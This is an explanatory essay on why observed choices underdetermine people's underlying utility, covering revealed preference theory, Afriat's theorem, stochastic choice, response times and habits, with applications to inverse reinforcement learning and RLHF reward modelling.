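# Revealed preference and underlying utility: why choices do not settle what people value

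## How utility is inferred from choices, and what the inference assumes

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chose when the alternatives were available. If a diner takes the soup when salad is also available, the observer ranks soup above salad for that diner. Economists have used this idea since 1938 to predict what people will buy and to judge which policies serve them, and many designers of AI systems now rely on it to estimate what people want. Both groups usually also infer a utility, a numerical measure of how much an option matters to the chooser, as distinct from how often the person chooses it. However, several different utilities can fit the same behaviour equally well, a problem called underdetermination.

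### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

By the 1930s economists had grown uneasy about utility. They explained purchases by supposing that people maximise their satisfaction, but nobody could measure satisfaction. When pressed to say what utility was, Austrian economists gave a circular answer. Samuelson (1970) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, that they said people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction.

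Theorists had already replaced measurable utility with indifference curves, which join combinations of goods a person likes equally well. In his 1938 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that this change did not go far enough. He reasoned that if introspection cannot establish how utility behaves, it cannot establish the slope of an indifference curve either, so even the newest analysis contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to start from prices and quantities, which anyone can record, and work out which patterns of purchases someone maximising utility could never produce.

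His answer needs only two observations. Suppose a shopper buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, and later buys a different basket x₂ at prices p₂. Write p·x for what basket x costs at prices p. If x₂ cost no more than x₁ on the first occasion, the shopper could have had x₂ and passed it over, which reveals a preference for x₁. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids the opposite revelation on the second occasion:

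if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

Suppose a shopper, Dana, buys only bread and cheese. In the first week, a loaf costs $1 and a wedge of cheese costs $2. Dana spends $10 on two loaves and four wedges, although four loaves and two wedges would have cost $8. In the second week, the prices swap, and Dana spends $10 on four loaves and two wedges, although the first week's basket would now cost $8. Each week Dana rejects the other week's basket even though it is cheaper, so no fixed ranking of baskets in which more food is better can produce both purchases.

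If Dana instead buys one loaf and eight wedges in the second week, again for $10, the two weeks satisfy the axiom. The first week's basket would have cost $8 in the second week, so Dana has revealed a preference for the new basket. The new basket would have cost $17 in the first week, more than Dana could spend, so the first week's purchase doesn't reveal the opposite preference.

Samuelson found the test adequate for two goods. With more than two goods, a shopper can pass every pairwise comparison and still have preferences that form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out longer cycles would complete the theory but could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950 with the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

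Samuelson set out to do without utility, but by 1948 he was writing that the shopper "reveals his preference pattern", with the proviso "if there is such a consistent pattern". The aim had shifted, because an observer can hope to recover a preference that behaviour reveals. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) accordingly treats revealed preference as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories.

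### What Afriat's theorem shows

Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows a consumer's entire demand function, which is what the person would buy at every possible set of prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Sydney Afriat took up the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases in 1967. His theorem concerns circles of revealed preference in which at least one link is strict, meaning that the basket the shopper passed over cost less than the one bought. If the list contains no such circle, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function can account for every purchase in it; otherwise, no strictly increasing utility function can.

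The proof comes with a recipe. For each observation t, find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought at t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar at t. The utility function U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] then fits the data.

The recipe gives more than one utility function for Dana's two consistent weeks. If we set the first basket's utility at 0 and both values of λ at 1, the inequalities require only that the second basket's utility lie between 2 and 7. Choosing 2 gives one utility function and choosing 7 gives another. Both reproduce the two purchases exactly, but they rank other baskets differently. Under the first function, six loaves and three wedges score 2, while nine wedges with no bread score 1. Under the second, the scores are 2 and 6. An adviser deciding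 which of these baskets to send Dana would get opposite answers from the two functions.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a two-step test of whether people value one group of goods independently of what else they buy. The first step finds numbers of the kind Afriat used. Many sets of numbers can fit the same choices, so the second step may show a violation with one set and none with another.

The theorem also assumes that people prefer more goods to fewer. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function, under which the shopper is indifferent between all options, fits every possible dataset. An economist can therefore learn about preferences from prices and purchases only after ruling out that case by assumption.

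Observing more choices does not necessarily solve the problem. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, show that an analyst can pick utilities that fit larger and larger finite datasets but never approach the one that generated the choices, even where a theory allows only one utility for a complete set of preferences. They also show that recovery works under certain conditions, mainly that people choose among money payments that depend on uncertain events and prefer a payment that is larger in every event. Identification, which means ruling out all but one utility or one family of equivalent utilities, therefore requires both data and stated assumptions.

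### A summary of choices, or what a person cares about

Afriat's utility function summarises a list of purchases and lets an economist extrapolate to purchases nobody has observed. Samuelson's lecture draws an analogy with physics, where it is useful to describe a falling apple as following the path that minimises a certain integral, though nobody thinks the apple wants to minimise anything. He was attracted to the same kind of compact description in economics, where one revenue function for a firm with ninety-nine inputs can replace ninety-nine separate demand functions.

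"Utility" also means how much people care about things. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which rationalise what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes the two coincide. Beshears and colleagues accept a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla as good evidence of what the child likes. By contrast, they consider a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A utility function fitted to the worker's portfolio would imply a taste for concentrated risk, but she may simply be mistaken about where the risk lies.

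Some economists hold that preferences are simply patterns of choice, so a utility function that summarizes a person's choices leaves out nothing about their preferences. Anyone who wants to use choices to help people, or to build a machine that does, needs a measure of how much an option matters to the chooser. From here on, "underlying utility" means utility in that sense.

Choices are still valuable evidence about underlying utility. They are hard to fake, since a person can tell a pollster they would pay more for clean electricity without spending anything, but actually buying it raises their bill every month. Choices are also detailed. A year of grocery receipts contains thousands of small trade-offs at known prices, most of which the shopper could not have quantified in an interview. And choices are available for people who cannot explain themselves, such as a toddler or a patient who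 can no longer speak. Articulate adults have a milder form of this difficulty. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) accepts that asking people about their attitudes is useful, but notes that their reasons may be too complicated to put fully into words, and that the reason a person gives a researcher may differ from the one they privately accept.

### Four unknowns

What an observer sees is an action. The action depends on at least four things, which a single equation can hold:

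action = R(u, b, M).

Here u is the person's utility, b is the person's beliefs about what each option will bring, and M is the menu, the set of options available at the time. R is the choice rule, which covers whatever turns the other three into an action, including errors. The observer knows the action and wants to infer u. Without independent evidence about b, M and R, an apparent change in u could instead be a change in any of them.

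Inferring utility from a choice requires an assumption about what the chooser believes. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who ignores beliefs will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful and predict that Sam would eat it again. Suppose that Sam assigns a utility of 0 to refusing the spoon, 10 to avocado and −50 to wasabi, and is 95 per cent sure that the paste is avocado. Eating it then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7. A wasabi enthusiast who knows what is on the spoon and values it at 7 also eats it, with the same expected gain. From this choice alone, an observer cannot tell which of them likes wasabi without knowing what each believes is on the spoon.

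Philosophers of economics call this the argument from belief. Beshears and colleagues apply the same reasoning to saving. The same low savings could come from a household that cares little about its later years and foresees its medical bills correctly, or from one that cares a good deal about those years but underestimates the bills.

More choices of the same kind need not settle what a person's utilities are. In the standard model, a person weighs the utility of an act in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of rain, and carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to them if it rains and −3 if it stays dry. The expected utility of carrying it is 1.5. It is also 1.5 for a second person who puts the chance of rain at one in four and values the umbrella at 12 in the rain and −2 in the dry. In general, any other beliefs that give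 each state some chance will fit the same choices if the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one, because every act then keeps its expected utility. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) concludes that where utility may vary with the state, even a complete record of someone's preferences over acts does not determine the person's actual beliefs. For the same reason, it does not determine their utilities.

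*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must describe options partly as the chooser sees them, so that Sam's option might become "eating what looks like avocado". It denies that this makes preference a state of mind. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) rejects that position and holds that preferences are a person's own comparative judgements of options, all things considered. Both accept that somebody has to find out what Sam thought the paste was, and this matters more for inference than their disagreement.

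### The Luce rule and a record of lunches

Suppose a person eats 100 lunches at a canteen that offers soup and salad, and chooses soup 70 times and salad 30 times. Read strictly, these choices violate the weak axiom, because they reveal a preference for soup over salad on some days and for salad over soup on others. To infer a utility from these choices, the observer needs a choice rule that allows for variation.

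The usual one is the Luce rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. AI researchers know it as Boltzmann rationality, from its resemblance to a formula in statistical physics. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility:

P(x) ∝ exp(β u(x)).

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over the whole menu makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) measures how consistently the person takes the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes choice as completely random when β is zero and as approaching perfect maximisation as β grows without limit. When an option's outcome is uncertain, expected utility replaces u(x), which brings the person's beliefs into the formula.

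With two options the rule has a convenient consequence. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(soup) / P(salad) = exp(β [u(soup) − u(salad)]).

In the lunch example, the person chose soup over salad 70 times in 100. With β set to 1, soup's utility exceeds salad's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Utility has no natural unit, so this difference is meaningful only when compared with others. If the same person, under the same rule, chose soup over a sandwich 90 times in 100, the difference would be ln(90/10), or about 2.2, and the observer would infer that the person prefers soup to the sandwich more strongly than soup to the salad.

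AI developers make the same inference on a much larger scale. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program searches for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. The method assumes that the person is approximately maximising a sum of rewards over time, with reward in the role of utility. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs of an AI model and mark the one they prefer. Developers estimate a reward that makes those choices probable, commonly by the Luce rule, and then train the model to produce outputs that score well on it. If raters prefer one output to another in 70 of 100 comparisons, the rule with β at 1 gives the preferred output a reward 0.85 higher, as it did for the soup. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace both methods to rational choice theory. They find a similar assumption in recommender systems, many of which treat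 the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding.

The 0.85 depends on what the observer assumes about the other unknowns. The observer assumes that soup and salad were the only options on all 100 days and that the diner noticed both. The diner is also assumed to have known how each would taste, so that no lunch was an experiment, and not to have been responding to anyone's threats or disapproval. The observer treats the 30 salads as random departures from a steady liking for soup, and none of the 70 soups as habit. The observer also sets β to 1, which no count of lunches can confirm. The next sections remove these assumptions one at a time, keeping the record at 70 soups and 30 salads.

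## Random variation and error in choice

The 30 salads in the lunch record may be random errors, or the diner may have preferred salad on those days, had no preference, or wanted variety. Each explanation implies a different utility. Experiments that ask people the same question several times show how common such variation is, and some help identify its source.

### How often people reverse a choice

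Economists usually study reversals with lotteries, because they can describe the options exactly and hide a repeated question among many similar ones. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between lotteries in 37 pairs, showing each pair four times but never twice in a row. The students did not learn their winnings until the end, so results could not explain a change in their choices. All but three students changed their choice on at least one pair, but in 81 per cent of cases a student chose the same lottery from a pair all four times. In an earlier experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, with 80 participants and three repetitions, the figure was about 78 per cent.

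Consistency varied widely between pairs. The Zurich students saw some pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had classed as easy and some they had classed as hard, and gave mixed answers on about half of the hard pairs and fewer than 2 per cent of the easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs and used it to calculate the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries in each repeated pair. The smaller the difference, the less consistently the students chose, which is the pattern that the Luce rule assumes.

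People also become more consistent with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5 per cent of participants always chose as if following a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. Someone who saw only the first round would have thought these people's preferences much less settled than they later proved to be.

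### Four explanations for the same record

The literature offers four main explanations for reversals, aside from people still learning what they like. One is response error, in which utility is steady but the chooser sometimes misreads a number, loses concentration or adds up badly. These slips change the outcome more often when the options are close in value.

Utility itself may also fluctuate with the chooser's mood, appetite or thoughts. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show how this can mislead an observer. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's utility for x dollars is x^α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. The person prefers the certain $5 whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. Yet once Bhatia and Loomes add response error, the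 person takes the gamble in 53 per cent of choices. The gamble is never more than about 0.66 units of utility worse than the $5 but is sometimes 3 units better, so errors often overturn the preference for the $5 and seldom overturn a strong preference for the gamble.

By the same arithmetic, a man who takes this gamble 53 per cent of the time can be more cautious than a woman who takes it 47 per cent of the time. If his tastes fluctuate and hers do not, his average α is about 0.90 and hers about 0.95, and a lower α means more caution. Bhatia and Loomes think that real choices reflect both fluctuating tastes and response error. People sometimes choose plainly inferior gambles, which they would never do if only their tastes fluctuated, but they do so far less often than they would with response error alone.

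Indifference is a simpler explanation for inconsistent choices. Someone who values two options equally can pick either one at different times without making a mistake. In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that this reading would probably make indifference pervasive, since any inconsistency could count as a tie. When Dohmen and Gerasimou tested how much indifference could explain, about a quarter of their participants made 75 choices that fitted a single ranking with ties allowed, and about half of that group revealed at least one tie. Indifference can therefore account for all the reversals of roughly one participant in eight.

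Finally, people may vary their choices on purpose. When Agranov and Ortoleva warned participants that the same question would come three times in a row, 71 per cent still varied their answer at least once. About 29 per cent paid at least once for a coin flip to decide for them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this as good evidence that some people like to randomise when the possibility is obvious, but doubt that it explains ordinary inconsistency. After the four repetitions, they let their students choose the mix of four balls in an urn that would decide between the two lotteries. If students had been randomising on purpose, their earlier answers should have resembled the urn they picked. On the 945 occasions when a student chose a mixed urn, the earlier answers matched its proportions only 15 per cent of the time. A student who had randomised each answer with the urn's odds would have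 matched about 40 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, 221 participants paid for a coin flip only 4.5 per cent of the time.

The explanations matter to anyone who wants to act on the lunch record. Suppose the record shows 70 soups and 30 salads, and the canteen decides to serve soup every day.

| Source of the 30 salads | What the diner values | Effect of serving only soup |
|---|---|---|
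| Response error | Soup more than salad on all 100 days | A better lunch on 30 days |
| Fluctuating utility | Soup more on 70 days, salad more on 30 | A worse lunch on 30 days |
| Indifference | Soup and salad equally | None |
| Deliberate randomising | A mixture more than either dish alone | A worse set of lunches |

When a diner's utility fluctuates, the dish they choose most often can be the one that gives them less utility on average. If soup is better by 1 unit on 70 days and salad is better by 5 units on the other 30, salad is better on average by (30 × 5 − 70 × 1)/100 = 0.8 units. A canteen that could offer only one dish should then offer salad, even though the diner chose it less often.

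### What 70 soups and 30 salads leave open

If the observer attributes the variation to response error and adopts the Luce rule, the record fixes only the product of β and the utility difference, at about 0.85. The estimated difference is then about 0.85 if β is 1, 1.69 if β is 0.5, and 0.42 if β is 2. The observer therefore can't tell from the record whether the diner has a mild preference and follows it carefully or has a strong one and follows it carelessly. A thousand more lunches would give a more precise value for the product but wouldn't separate its two parts.

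Comparisons with other dishes help only if β stays the same across choices. The diner chose soup over a sandwich 90 times in 100, so that preference seemed about 2.6 times as strong as the one for soup over salad. But if the sandwich was easier to judge, so that β was 2.6 for that choice and 1 for the other, the two utility differences were equal.

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, give evidence that β varies a good deal. They paid people to identify which lottery had the higher expected value (the average payout weighted by probability) in 2,220 problems. Each problem had a right answer, so the error rates showed which features make lotteries hard to compare. Enke and Shubatt turned these features into an index of complexity and applied it to about a million ordinary lottery choices. The rate at which people contradicted themselves was 35 to 39 percentage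 points higher in very complex problems than in very simple ones. Letting β depend on complexity made their model fit the choices 14 per cent better. This improved the fit more than all the modifications of utility in prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice.

Lapses cause a different problem. Suppose the diner pays no attention at 60 of the 100 lunches and in effect tosses a coin, which yields 30 soups and 30 salads. At the other 40 lunches the diner thinks about it and takes soup every time. The total is again 70 soups and 30 salads, yet this person always prefers soup when attending. If ℓ is the share of lunches with a lapse and p is the share of attentive lunches at which the diner takes soup, then

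share of soup = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)p.

Many combinations of lapse rate and p, the probability of choosing the preferred option when attentive, give a choice frequency of 0.7. For example, p is 0.7 if the person never lapses and 0.9 if they lapse at half of all lunches. At β = 1, the corresponding utility differences are 0.85 and 2.2. If they lapse at 60 per cent of lunches, p is 1, which the Luce rule cannot produce with any finite utility difference. An observer who ignores lapses will therefore mistake a distracted person for someone with a weak preference.

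### Which errors average out

Random error makes it harder to infer the size of a preference than its direction. If the diner is as likely to overrate the soup as to underrate it by the same amount on any given day, the errors balance over many lunches, and the diner chooses the dish with the higher utility most of the time. The observer's estimate of how often the diner chooses soup also becomes more precise, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 100 lunches and about 0.46 after 10,000.

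Unlike random error, systematic error does not average out over repeated choices. Suppose the menu board always makes the soup sound 1 unit better than it is. The diner's true utility for soup could be 0.15 below that for salad, and soup would still appear to have an advantage of 0.85. After ten thousand lunches, an observer could estimate the 0.85 very precisely and still wrongly conclude that the diner values soup more than salad.

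Random error can also systematically bias the observer's estimate. Enke and Shubatt consider a person who cares only about expected value and chooses between a lottery and a certain payment worth slightly less. The lottery is the better option, so errors can only make the person choose it less often. As the lottery becomes more complicated, the person makes more errors and chooses it less often, approaching half the time. The observer sees the person avoiding complicated lotteries and infers risk aversion. If the certain payment is worth more than the lottery, the same errors make the person look risk-seeking. The errors cancel only if the researcher has balanced the two kinds of problem.

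### Riskless lotteries and the dispute over them

Systematic errors are hardest to detect when they look like preferences. People typically pay more than the expected value for a small chance of winning money and less than the expected value for a large chance. Both tendencies reverse for losses. Many economists interpret this fourfold pattern as part of people's preferences about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether the pattern would appear in tasks that involved no risk.

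Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Participants chose between the boxes and a series of certain amounts that rose by $1 at a time, and the point at which they switched from the boxes to the certain amount gave their valuation. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the version he calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the total money in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Because that payment carries no risk, a participant's attitude to risk cannot justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

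In the main experiment, 184 people valued both versions of 12 such tasks. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was 80 per cent as strong. People who deviated more in the mirrors also tended to deviate more in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make when an option takes a lot of work to evaluate, and that economists shouldn't count such mistakes when they judge what is good for people.

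Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and blamed a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. In a revised version of the comment, they add that noisy answers alone can create the pattern. Suppose half of all participants answer correctly and half answer at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The average valuation of 10 boxes of $25 is then $7.50 instead of $2.50, and that of 90 boxes is $17.50 instead of $22.50. The group appears to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even though no participant has that tendency.

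In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants made fewer errors as they went through them. He also objected to his critics' use of medians. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the usual direction, and about three-quarters of the individual deviations went the same way. This skew does not rule out noise, because random answers to the fourfold tasks on a scale from $0 to $25 would fall on that side at least three-quarters of the time. A further comment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms* (2025), reports that 55 per cent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25, and attributes most of the riskless pattern to these participants' random choices.

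*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested the confusion directly by giving 1,200 people risky and riskless choices modelled on Oprea's. Someone who cared only about the expected amount would have taken the simpler, safe-looking option half the time. In each person's first set of tasks, participants took it in 78 per cent of risky choices and 60 per cent of riskless ones. With a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk, the figures were 76 and 53 per cent. People who got the reminder still chose the smaller payment in 27 per cent of the riskless tasks, but their errors no longer favoured the safe-looking option by much. In another of the paper's experiments, participants filled in what each option could pay before choosing. Those who wrongly described a riskless task as risky took the safe-looking option 71 per cent of the time, against 53 per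 cent for the rest.

Given these results, confusion is the most likely source of most of the riskless pattern. It also explains Oprea's correlation, since a person who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will apply the same attitude to risk in both. The mirrors therefore give only weak grounds for dismissing people's caution about real lotteries as a mistake. But Bernheim and colleagues found that tests of whether people understood a task failed to detect many objectively poor choices, so a person who understands a real lottery may still choose badly. Oprea stresses in *Reply to Data Colada* that he never rejected prospect theory as a description of what people do; the dispute is over whether that behaviour reflects what they want.

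### What response times add

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants were slower on the hard pairs, for example. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used this pattern in *Time Will Tell* (2021) to infer a preference from noisy choices without assuming any particular distribution for the noise.

Their argument concerns the gap D between the two options as the chooser perceives it at a given moment. D varies from day to day, and its average is the true utility difference. They assume that a larger gap, in either direction, produces a faster choice. A soup chosen within two seconds then indicates a gap in soup's favour above a certain size, and a salad chosen within two seconds indicates a gap at least as large in salad's favour. Now suppose that for every time limit, however short, the diner has chosen soup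 within it at least as often as salad. Large gaps in favour of soup are then at least as common as equally large gaps in favour of salad, whatever counts as large. Since

average of D = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv,

and the bracket is never negative, the average cannot favour salad.

With this method, the canteen would have avoided its mistake. The diner with fluctuating tastes preferred soup by 1 unit on 70 days and salad by 5 units on 30, so we would expect faster choices on the salad days. If each salad choice took one second and each soup choice three, the count at a limit of two seconds would be 30 salads and no soups. The condition would fail, so the observer would know not to rely on the majority.

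Response times can even separate β from utility if the observer is willing to assume more. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a chooser gathers noisy evidence at an average rate v, which is proportional to the utility difference, and stops when the total in favour of one option reaches a threshold a. With the noise scaled to one, the model implies that

ln[P(soup)/P(salad)] = 2av, and (average choice)/(average decision time) = v/a,

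where soup counts as +1 and salad as −1. The lunch record gives 2av = 0.85 and an average choice of 0.4. If the diner takes one second on average, v is about 0.41 and a about 1.03. If the diner takes four seconds, v is about 0.21 and a about 2.06. The slower diner has half the preference and twice the caution, a distinction that the count of lunches could never show.

Shen Li and colleagues applied this relation to machine learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, their program learned people's preferences faster when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most where preferences were strong, because when nearly everyone picks the same option, the choices alone reveal little about how strongly people prefer it.

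All of these methods depend on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. But the diner whose attention lapses may also choose quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that people also speed up during an experiment as they get used to the screen. An observer could mistake this for growing conviction.

### Noise in the feedback that trains AI models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on comparisons that vary in the same ways. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with this method, agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

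That figure fits two different groups of raters. Suppose each rater independently picks the better output 84 per cent of the time and errs on the rest. Two raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73 per cent. The agreement is the same if no rater errs but 84 per cent prefer one output and 16 per cent the other. A developer should disregard the minority answers as mistakes in the first group, but in the second, a reward fitted to the pooled answers overrides what 16 per cent of raters want. To tell the groups apart, the developer has to ask the same raters the same question again.

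Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied repeated moral judgements by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 participants they analysed completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six comparisons recurred twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced.

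Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much a simple statistical model of their choices shifted between sessions. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions from three of the four sessions tested also grew worse over time.

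Some of this variation looks like more than noise. Models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. If people had fixed values and a constant rate of error, the interval would make no difference. Participants who deliberated longer were somewhat less consistent, as expected if they found the choices hard. But participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable answered faster than those whose answers varied around a stable model, which may point to carelessness.

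Even a clear trend would not show that people had changed their minds. Many participants considered fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over weeks, and that researchers will also need people's reasons for their choices.

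## Habits, slips and other behaviour that serves no current goal

The explanations for the 30 salads so far all involve a choice between soup and salad at every lunch, even if sometimes a careless one. But much of what people do involves no choice of this kind. At lunch the diner also blinks, pulls a finger back from a hot bowl and picks up the spoon with the right hand. Anyone who infers utility from behaviour has to decide which of these movements count as choices, and cannot do so from a recording of the lunch alone.

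### Movements that are not choices

A reflex, such as pulling a finger back from a hot bowl, happens before the person has weighed anything. A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound, and people with Tourette syndrome often wish they did not make theirs. In a slip of action, a person means to do one thing and does another. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who, perhaps thinking about his research, heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he turns towards an open one. An observer who assumed that every step served a goal would wrongly conclude that the professor liked the closed door or believed it was open.

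The professor made this slip because he habitually used that door. In *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals* (2007), Wood and Neal describe habits as behaviour that cues in people's surroundings have come to control. A cue can be a place, the action that usually comes just before the habit, or a person who is usually there.

Even deliberate acts have features that the person doesn't care about. Suppose the diner holds the spoon in the right hand at 95 of the 100 lunches. An observer who treats this as a choice and applies the Luce rule with β at 1 would estimate that the right hand's utility exceeds the left's by ln(95/5), or about 2.9, compared with 0.85 for soup over salad. The observer would conclude that the diner cares over three times as much about which hand they use as about which food they eat, and would rather eat salad right-handed than soup left-handed.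 If the diner had used the right hand every time, the estimated difference would be infinite. Automatic movements tend to be very regular, so this method assigns some of the largest utilities to behaviour that involves the least choice.

Habits can also distort the comparison between soup and salad itself. Suppose the diner walks to the soup counter without thinking at a share h of lunches, and at the others takes soup with probability p. Then

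share of soup = h + (1 − h)p.

Soup accounts for 0.7 of the recorded choices. If h is 0.4, p is 0.5 and the diner has no preference. If h is 0.6, p is 0.25, and at β = 1 the diner prefers salad by about 1.1. Random lapses make a preference look weaker than it is, but a habit can make it look reversed.

### The devaluation test and the stale popcorn

To find out whether an action is a habit, psychologists make its outcome worthless and see whether the action continues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original procedure, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then devalue the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating it. Finally, they return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats learn nothing new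 from pressing it. After moderate training, rats press less if the food has been devalued than if they still want it, but after long training they keep pressing. In the equation action = R(u, b, M), devaluation changes only u, so an action that stays the same did not depend on u.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) ran a similar test on people. They gave 98 filmgoers at a campus cinema a box of popcorn to eat during 15 minutes of trailers. The boxes were assigned at random and held popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. Another 60 people ate fresh or stale popcorn while watching music videos in a campus meeting room. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked participants how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fresh popcorn 3.6 on average and the stale popcorn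 2.7, and those with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as anyone else.

In a second experiment, 89 filmgoers had to hold the box by a handle, so some could eat only with their usual hand and others only with the hand they seldom used. The table shows how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points. Strong and weak habits are one standard deviation above and below the average.

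| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 | −1 | −6 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 | +9 | −13 |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63 per cent of the box, and the 10-point difference between stale and fresh was small enough to be due to chance. In the meeting room, people with similarly strong habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh, so their eating there was better evidence of what they thought of the popcorn. Eating with the other hand had a similar effect, which the researchers say is because people could no longer eat automatically.

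The evidence is suggestive but not strong. If habits did not affect how people responded to freshness in each setting, chance would produce patterns at least this strong about 4 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second. The researchers also could not assign habits at random, so frequent popcorn eaters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Asking people why they do something may not reveal that it is a habit. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good or gave a similar answer. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that when familiar surroundings bring an action to mind, people may mistake it for their own choice or intention.

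### Why habits are hard to create in the laboratory

If repetition creates habits, people who practise an action for longer should respond less when its outcome loses value. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this result with 31 participants who pressed keys to earn snacks. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments and failed each time. In the last one, 51 people earned chocolates and popcorn. One group trained for a day and made about 2,100 key presses on average, while the other trained for three days and made about 11,400. To lower the value of one snack, the researchers then let participants eat as much of it as they wanted. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterwards, by similar amounts.

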